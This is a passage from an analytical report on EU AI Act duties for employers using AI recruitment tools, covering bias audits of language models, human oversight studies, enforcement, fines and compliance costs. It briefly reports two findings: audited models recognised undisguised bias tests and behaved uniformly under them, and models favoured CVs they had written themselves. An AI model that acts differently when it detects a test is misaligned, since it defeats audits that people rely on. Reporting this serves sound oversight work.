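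If the gap remained within each type of job, the company should find where it arises by calculating the ratio for the software's ranking and again for the people recruiters invite. It should then check whether the men and women differed in relevant qualifications, and whether the ranker penalises something like a career break. The company could also miss a gap, since equal rates for men and women overall can conceal a low rate for women over 50.

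### The four-fifths rule and small samples

A ratio of 0.70 would fail the American "four-fifths rule", under which US authorities generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Vendors with American customers may quote the rule. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) warns that it is a rule of thumb from US practice and may not apply in the EU.

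EU equality law sets no such threshold for indirect discrimination. In Seymour-Smith (1999), a case about a British rule on unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition at issue. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look large enough to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could matter if it persisted for a long time. In a German court, therefore, neither a vendor's report of a ratio of 0.82 nor one of 0.78 would settle whether the manufacturer had discriminated.

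The ratio is unreliable when few people apply. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for one job, and 18 men and 8 women advance. The ratio is 0.67, slightly worse than before, but the z-score is only 1.1, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. If two more women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.83. Even with 1,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.88.

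The manufacturer should therefore combine similar vacancies over a year or more. Even then, there may be too few applicants from a small ethnic group, and the lack of a statistically significant result would not show that the ranker is fair.

### Testing with invented CVs

An employer can avoid both small samples and sensitive data by testing the system with invented applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to write CVs that are equivalent in every job-relevant respect, change one signal such as the name, submit them all and compare the results. Any consistent difference must then come from that signal. But invented CVs will not show, for example, that real women rank lower because more of them have career breaks, so this method complements comparing selection rates.

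*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 language models of the kind that vendors can build into recruitment tools, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level American jobs and had to decide whether to invite the applicants to a telephone interview. The profiles in each pair were identical except for a name typical of black or white Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, recommended applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or recommended applicants with black names more often, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also recommended men more often, by 1.9 points, while most later models recommended women more often, by up to 5.8 points. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

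EU equality law protects men as well as women, so a model that favours women also creates legal risk. The biased model's age matters too, because the legacy rule gives a vendor that built its ranker on a 2023 model a reason to keep using that model.

A later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two that anyone can download (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). Its 40,726 requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with names varied to signal race and sex. The models scored applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which neither audit covers.

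The order of the applications made at least as much difference as the names. The first applicant in a group of four gained about a tenth of a place on average, whoever it was. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. It also found that order influenced the choice between two CVs, but it found little or no bias by name, including Indian surnames associated with caste. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a simple pass or fail.

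These results are only partly reassuring about names. The audits tested models with short, standard instructions, whereas a commercial CV ranker adds its own instructions, data and settings. Most of the names were chosen for American groups, so the results are weak evidence of how a tool in Germany treats Turkish names. Bias may also have other triggers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six freely downloadable models, including Llama 3.2 and Mistral, gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive language. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's sex or race, which a real application may not contain.

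Some biases are unrelated to protected groups, so a test by sex or ethnicity would miss them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favour CVs they wrote themselves. By their measure, the bias against CVs written by people ranged from 67% to 82%, even when content quality was comparable. An applicant might therefore gain an advantage by using the same model as the employer's vendor to write a CV.

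A vendor's statement that its product "passed a bias audit" means little without details of the audit. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten leading models and finds that the tests disagree about which model is the most biased. The manufacturer should ask which version of the product the vendor tested, on which groups and with how many CVs.

An employer that runs its own test should change the order of the CVs and mix the pairs in with other applications. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the models almost always recognised an undisguised test, and they gave identical CVs the same rank every time, so such a test would make almost any tool look fair.

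### Do human reviewers correct a biased tool?

Employers often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. A 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, suggests that this may not help much. The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 participants recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Asian, black or Hispanic men, all four similarly qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable.

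Without AI, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often. The researchers then showed them simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. For well-paid jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates in 90% of cases when the AI recommended only white candidates, and in 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With moderately biased recommendations, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's preferences. Some participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices towards them.

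The participants were not professional recruiters, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. It was also reasonable for them to follow the AI, because they had to choose three of four equally good candidates and could not tell from one scenario that the recommendation was biased. Reviewers might resist more when the AI recommends someone clearly weaker, which the experiment did not test. But recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates, and a biased ranking can do harm in those decisions without anyone noticing.

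The Danish study by Kaya and Bogers gives a more hopeful picture. They analysed 58,765 searches for candidates by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. An AI system suggested 100 people for each job, and recruiters could use the list or ignore it. The researchers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so that 1 means parity:

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
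|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and also searched themselves | 0.85 |

Recruiters improved on the AI's suggestions. The fairest group, with a ratio of 0.88, was the candidates they found themselves after looking at the list. Ratios were also higher for candidates recruiters contacted than for those they only saw, which is consistent with closer attention leading to fairer choices.

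Recruiters chose when to use the list rather than being randomly assigned to it, and they often based that choice on the industry or the difficulty of the job. Those differences may explain part of the result, but the mix of jobs does not explain the whole gap, because men were still over-represented in about 85% of job categories. The ratios also compare candidates with everyone in the database, regardless of qualifications. One of the study's two authors works for Jobindex. Recruiters did not see names, photographs or sex in the search results, which may have helped them.

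Jobindex's experience also shows that collecting less data can make fairness harder to measure. It stopped asking new users for their sex in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. To measure fairness, the researchers had to infer users' sex from their first names. They could do this very accurately for about 95% of people, but inferring ethnicity the same way would have raised the legal problems described above.

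### Letting AI ask the questions

AI can also help without recommending candidates. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), and the AI agent belonged to the participating recruitment firm.

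In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. Among those who started, the AI group was 6% more likely to stay that long, so part of the 17% reflects the extra offers. The researchers found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. In a separate group that could choose their interviewer, about 80% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by humans.

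Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to more consistent interviews, which drew out more relevant information. But eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a similar benefit in early-career technical hiring. Finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs. Neither study shows that an employer should let AI score applicants without human review. A firm hiring maintenance technicians in Germany also cannot assume it would get the same results as a call centre in the Philippines.

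### What makes oversight effective

The AI Act will require employers to assign competent overseers but does not specify how the overseers should work. Advice on the subject usually includes four measures, none of which these studies tested directly.

| Measure | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Enough time for each case | Indirect support: choices at Jobindex became fairer with closer attention, but nobody varied the time |
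| Authority to overrule the tool | Probably necessary but not enough: Wilson's participants could ignore the AI and mostly followed it |
| A first judgement before seeing the score | Not tested: at Jobindex, recruiters who saw the AI's list first did better, but at a different task |
| Tracking how often people overrule the tool | Not tested |

An employer can at least compare the time needed to read the applications with the time the recruiter has available. If reading 85 applications takes seven hours and the recruiter has only two, the recruiter will rely on the ranking, whatever the company's policy is.

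**Authority.** Recruiters should not have to write a longer explanation when they disagree with the software than when they agree, because that makes agreeing the quickest way to finish the job. But more overruling is not always better. Roy and colleagues cite research from 2018 that linked managers' exceptions to job test recommendations with shorter employment. Some managers may overrule a sound recommendation on a hunch, so it is worth recording a brief reason whether the recruiter agrees or disagrees.

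Recruiters who judge an applicant before seeing the AI's score can compare a low score with their own judgement. Wilson's experiment does not show whether this works, because participants never judged the same candidates before and after seeing a recommendation. The Danish recruiters used the AI's list to look for additional people, not to check a score. Still, the measure is easy to try. The manufacturer could hide the ranking until the recruiter has marked 20 randomly chosen applications "invite", "reject" or "unsure".

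The manufacturer could record how often recruiters override the software by inviting someone it ranked low or rejecting someone it ranked high. A rate near zero could mean either that the ranking is very good or that nobody is checking it. To find out which, the company could occasionally give recruiters an invented application with an obviously wrong score and see whether they notice. The records would also help show whether the process counts as solely automated under the GDPR. In Germany, tracking individual recruiters would need the works council's agreement.

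Bias training has slightly more direct evidence. Wilson's participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before looking at the CVs were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. An employer could include such a test in its AI literacy training, but should not count on it to offset a biased ranking.

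The manufacturer could learn more by running its own trial. For six months, it could hide the ranking for a random half of its smaller vacancies until recruiters had made a provisional shortlist. It could then compare how long recruiters took in each half, how often they departed from the ranking, and who got an interview. The sample might be too small to detect a modest bias, but the trial should show whether recruiters choose differently when they make a shortlist before seeing the ranking.

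## Preparing now or waiting: enforcement, cost and the dispute over the delay

Employers looking at the 2027 schedule have reasons both to wait and to start now. Legislators have already moved the date once, much of the guidance is missing, and some countries have barely begun to set up supervision. But some of the preparation takes most of a year, and other laws already require part of it.

### Who supervises employers

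Each member state must name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess certain products. Most employers will deal only with the market surveillance authority. It can examine a vendor's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. It also accepts complaints from anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act, which could include a rejected applicant, a trade union or a rival vendor.

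Sources disagree about how many states have named their authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and three of them still awaited a final national decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the Act, counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority by 17 June, twelve that had made some progress and six that had named none.

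Germany was among the twelve. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July (Techkoll, *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll*, 2026). The same day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, announced that it was taking on the central role. This raises the institute's count from nine to at least ten.

CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* differs sharply from the institute's account, reporting that every state has notified its authorities. CMS probably counts existing regulators of products, finance and data protection that may have a role in supervision, while the institute asks whether a state has formally settled who supervises AI. The institute's question is more useful to an employer, which needs to know which authority it answers to.

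Even a formally appointed supervisor may not be ready to work. The institute lists Denmark as complete because a Danish law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. Perhaps the agency had been given the task by law but could not yet perform it.

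The manufacturer's main contact in Germany is the Bundesnetzagentur. Ireland has divided supervision among 15 existing bodies. The enterprise minister is the contact point there until a planned national AI office takes over. The company should find out which Irish body handles employment before it has an incident to report.

The Act still applies in a country that has no working authority. An authority set up later could investigate earlier breaches, subject to national time limits, and the Commission can open infringement proceedings against governments that are late in setting one up.

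### Platforms and equality bodies

The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission gives this status to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and LinkedIn has had it since 2023. If the manufacturer uses an AI feature inside LinkedIn to find candidates, the AI Office supervises LinkedIn, and the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the manufacturer's use of the feature. It is less clear who supervises a recruitment product that a platform sells separately, because the Act does not define when a system is "integrated" into a platform.

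Suppose the German authority suspects that the feature disadvantages women. It can ask the AI Office to investigate, giving its reasons, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the Office acts, it can inspect the platform's premises, demand access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the platform's average daily income or turnover to make it comply. The manufacturer would not pay the penalties for LinkedIn's breach, but it could lose the feature in the middle of a recruitment round.

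All 27 member states have named the equality and other bodies that can request AI Act documents under Article 77, with the number ranging from one in Hungary to 20 in Germany. In a country without a market surveillance authority, these bodies have nobody to send their requests to. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly (recital 36 of the Omnibus), so an employer under investigation for discrimination may receive requests both through the authority and directly from these bodies.

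### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's first formal step was to send requests for information to developers of large models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

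No AI Act penalty against an employer seems to have become public by early December, though with so many national bodies, a small case could easily go unnoticed. Authorities also have little to enforce against employers yet. They can act on banned practices, a missing deepfake label or a failure to support AI literacy, but not on the deployer duties in Article 26. National representatives compared their experience of AI literacy, banned practices and market surveillance at a meeting on 18 November, so they are working on the rules that already bind employers.

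Companies that manage people with software have faced greater legal risk from laws other than the AI Act. The rulings against Uber and Deliveroo and the €5 million fine for Foodinho were all based on data protection or equality law.

### The maximum fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three levels of fine, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two. The table compares the manufacturer with a small mid-cap with 600 staff and €100 million in turnover.

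| Breach | Limit in Article 99 | Manufacturer (€400 million) | Small mid-cap (€100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €35 million |
| Deployer duties (Article 26) or transparency (Article 50) | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €3 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €1 million |

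Three per cent of the manufacturer's turnover is €12 million, so the fixed €15 million applies. In the first two rows, the percentage comes to more than the fixed amount only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The Omnibus reversed the rule for small mid-caps, so the lower figure is now the maximum. But the new paragraph 6a covers only the second and third rows, so a small mid-cap that uses software to infer its employees' emotions risks the same €35 million as the manufacturer. Small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower figure on all three rows.

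Employers may soon face two definitions of a small mid-cap. On 24 November Parliament adopted another package of amendments, which sets the limits at 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The Council has not yet approved it. That package eases record-keeping under the GDPR, while the AI Act refers to a 2025 Commission recommendation that sets the limit at 750 employees. A company with 900 staff could then count as a small mid-cap for GDPR record-keeping but not for AI Act fines.

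Actual fines should be far below these limits in most cases. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately, and whether it cooperated and limited the harm. They must also consider fines for the same conduct under other laws. A company will be in a better position if it can produce a training record and a dated decision to suspend a faulty tool.

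Article 99 sets no EU-wide fine for failing to support AI literacy, to assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27, or to explain a decision under Article 86. Member states must set their own penalties for these breaches, and may choose warnings or other non-financial measures instead of fines. The German law contains rules on fines, but employers should check in each country whether fines cover the literacy duty. The manufacturer could face a fine in one of its two countries and a warning in the other for the same lack of training. However, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to the €15 million or 3% level for breaching any applicable provision, including the literacy duty.

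The manufacturer can already be fined up to €20 million under the GDPR if it lets the CV ranker reject applicants unlawfully. That is more than the €15 million maximum it will face as a deployer for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act from December 2027. The difference is larger for the small mid-cap, which can also be fined up to €20 million under the GDPR but only €3 million under Article 26.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

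Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system, without naming the source document. Mills says the range applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, whose makers can reuse some of their existing controls. HR software is not in that group, and Mills expects systems outside it to cost more. An employer with three high-risk HR tools would therefore be mistaken to budget €121,200, three times the upper figure.

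The range is also a poor guide to an employer's costs. Existing product-safety controls mainly help a provider, and the manufacturer would pay a provider's costs directly only if it became one itself. Otherwise, the vendor may spread some of those costs across its customers, including the manufacturer, through higher subscription prices.

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated costs separately for providers and deployers, then called users. It estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. For deployers, it estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time spent on human oversight. These figures are old, and the final Act gave deployers more duties than the proposal did.

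The Commission's estimates are also based on rather light oversight. If an hour of a recruiter's time costs €50, then €8,000 buys 160 hours a year, or about three hours a week. An overseer with 40 open vacancies would have about four and a half minutes a week for each, which is too little to read many applications. An employer that takes oversight seriously should expect to spend more than the Commission estimated, mostly on its own staff.

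### The dispute over the delay

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, called in an open letter for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. A Commission spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which included a delay.

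These companies are large employers as well as users and developers of AI, and the delay gave them 16 more months for HR tools. Business groups had disagreed about whether to tie the new date to the standards, but they all argued that companies could not comply with requirements nobody had yet spelled out. Among recruitment firms, agencies that rent their software gained time, while vendors that had finished their compliance work by the summer of 2026 lost an advantage over slower competitors.

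Trade unions opposed the delay. In November 2025, just before the Commission published its plans, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called on it to stop reopening the AI Act, the GDPR and other laws that protect people's digital rights. Unions had a particular reason to object, because employees still have no EU law on algorithmic management to protect them during the delay.

The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position. In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they supported simplification in principle but worried about how postponing the high-risk rules would affect fundamental rights. They asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. They also wanted to keep the literacy duty and the registration of tools that use the Article 6(3) exception. The legislators kept the registration requirement and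 a weaker literacy duty, but postponed all the deployer duties together.

The authorities had the better argument on transparency. Without a standard, it is hard for a vendor to test a ranking system, but an employer can still tell applicants that it ranks them with AI. The Commission might reply that employers first had to know which tools were high-risk, and that its own classification guidelines were late. That would justify a delay for borderline tools, such as a general assistant that summarises applications, but it is hard to see why it would justify one for a CV ranker, which any reader of Annex III can identify as high-risk.

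Supporters of the delay are right that an early start without standards would have produced a lot of paperwork of uncertain value. Critics can answer that the Commission, the standards bodies and national governments missed their own deadlines, and that applicants and workers must wait longer for protection as a result. Under the legacy rule, that wait may last well beyond December 2027 for people assessed by exempt tools launched during the extra 16 months.

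### Could the date move again?

Officially, the deadline will not be postponed again. In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the legislators wanted "to avoid further delays", and the Commission is still working towards the date. According to Uuk, it has published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers will need from 2 December 2027, and is collecting comments until 15 January 2027.

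There are reasons to doubt that the new date for HR tools will hold. The Commission firmly denied in July 2025 that it would delay the rules, then proposed a delay that November. Most of the standards are still missing, which was the main reason for the first delay. The political mood has not changed much either. Pliauškaitė reports that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI called for simpler rules in a blueprint presented on 30 November, and expects the push for simplification to continue. However, the blueprint is about industrial AI, and none of this amounts to a proposal to move the date for HR tools.

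Another delay would require a new law. The Omnibus took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a new law by about 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. But the EU has moved faster before, postponing several sustainability reporting duties in 2025 within about seven weeks of the Commission's proposal. If the Commission has not proposed another delay by the end of March, one becomes less likely, but employers cannot rule it out until the autumn.

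A second delay would also probably change more than the dates. The first one changed the literacy duty, the fines and the rules on cooperation between vendors and customers. An employer that waits for a new date could find that another duty has become stricter or looser.

### The manufacturer's choice

The best argument for waiting is that the legacy rule might leave the manufacturer with no deployer duties on 2 December 2027. Even if it does not, the vendors have not yet written the instructions the manufacturer must follow, and the Commission has not published its guidance for deployers. Detailed procedures written in December 2026 would need rewriting within a year. Companies that prepared on time for August 2026 have already seen those duties postponed by 16 months.

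Law firms nevertheless advise employers to start now. They also sell the help employers would need, so their advice deserves some caution. But much of it costs little to follow. For example, Morgan Lewis suggests asking HR vendors about their compliance plans, which takes a letter and some follow-up.

A rough calculation suggests that the risk of another delay is a weak reason to wait. Suppose the manufacturer spends €20,000 on preparation, and a quarter of that would be wasted if the date moved. If the chance of another delay is one in five, the expected waste is €1,000. Reading 400 applications for a single vacancy by hand, at five minutes each, takes about 33 hours and costs about €1,700 at €50 an hour. So if preparing late forced the company to switch off the ranking for one vacancy, it would lose more than it could expect to save by waiting. Even if the chance of another delay were one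 in two, the expected waste would be €2,500, which is less than the cost of reading the applications for two vacancies by hand.

These numbers are guesses, and they leave out the legacy rule. That rule is a better reason to wait because it could make most of the preparation unnecessary for years. Whether it does depends on the vendors' plans, so the manufacturer has to ask about them before deciding. If the CV ranker's vendor intends to replace the underlying model in 2028, the exemption will soon end. If the vendor promises in writing not to change the design until 2030, the manufacturer can postpone much of the work on that tool.

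The manufacturer should therefore start with the work it needs to do whatever happens to the date, which includes the steps its schedule sets for this winter and any impact assessment or privacy notice that the GDPR already requires. It can wait for the vendors' instructions before writing detailed rules for each tool and then training overseers on them. It has no reason to buy a certificate of deployer readiness, because no harmonised standard for deployers exists. A private hospital that needs a fundamental rights impact assessment can wait for the Commission's final template, which it will have to use anyway.

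The small mid-cap has a stronger case for waiting, especially if it rents only one high-risk tool and has no works council. Its maximum fine under Article 26 is a fifth of the manufacturer's, and it will need less time to prepare. It might do the inventory, the impact assessment and the letter to its vendor this winter, then leave the rest until the summer. It has the same reasons as the manufacturer to do those three things now, because the GDPR does not similarly reduce its fines for a company of that size.

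The manufacturer's next major decision is due by 31 March 2027, the last day to give notice on the CV ranker's contract. By then it should know the vendor's answer and whether the Commission has proposed another delay. If the vendor will not commit to a compliance date or notify it of design changes, the company should end the contract even if a new delay looks likely, because it would otherwise depend on a supplier that may be no better prepared for the next date.
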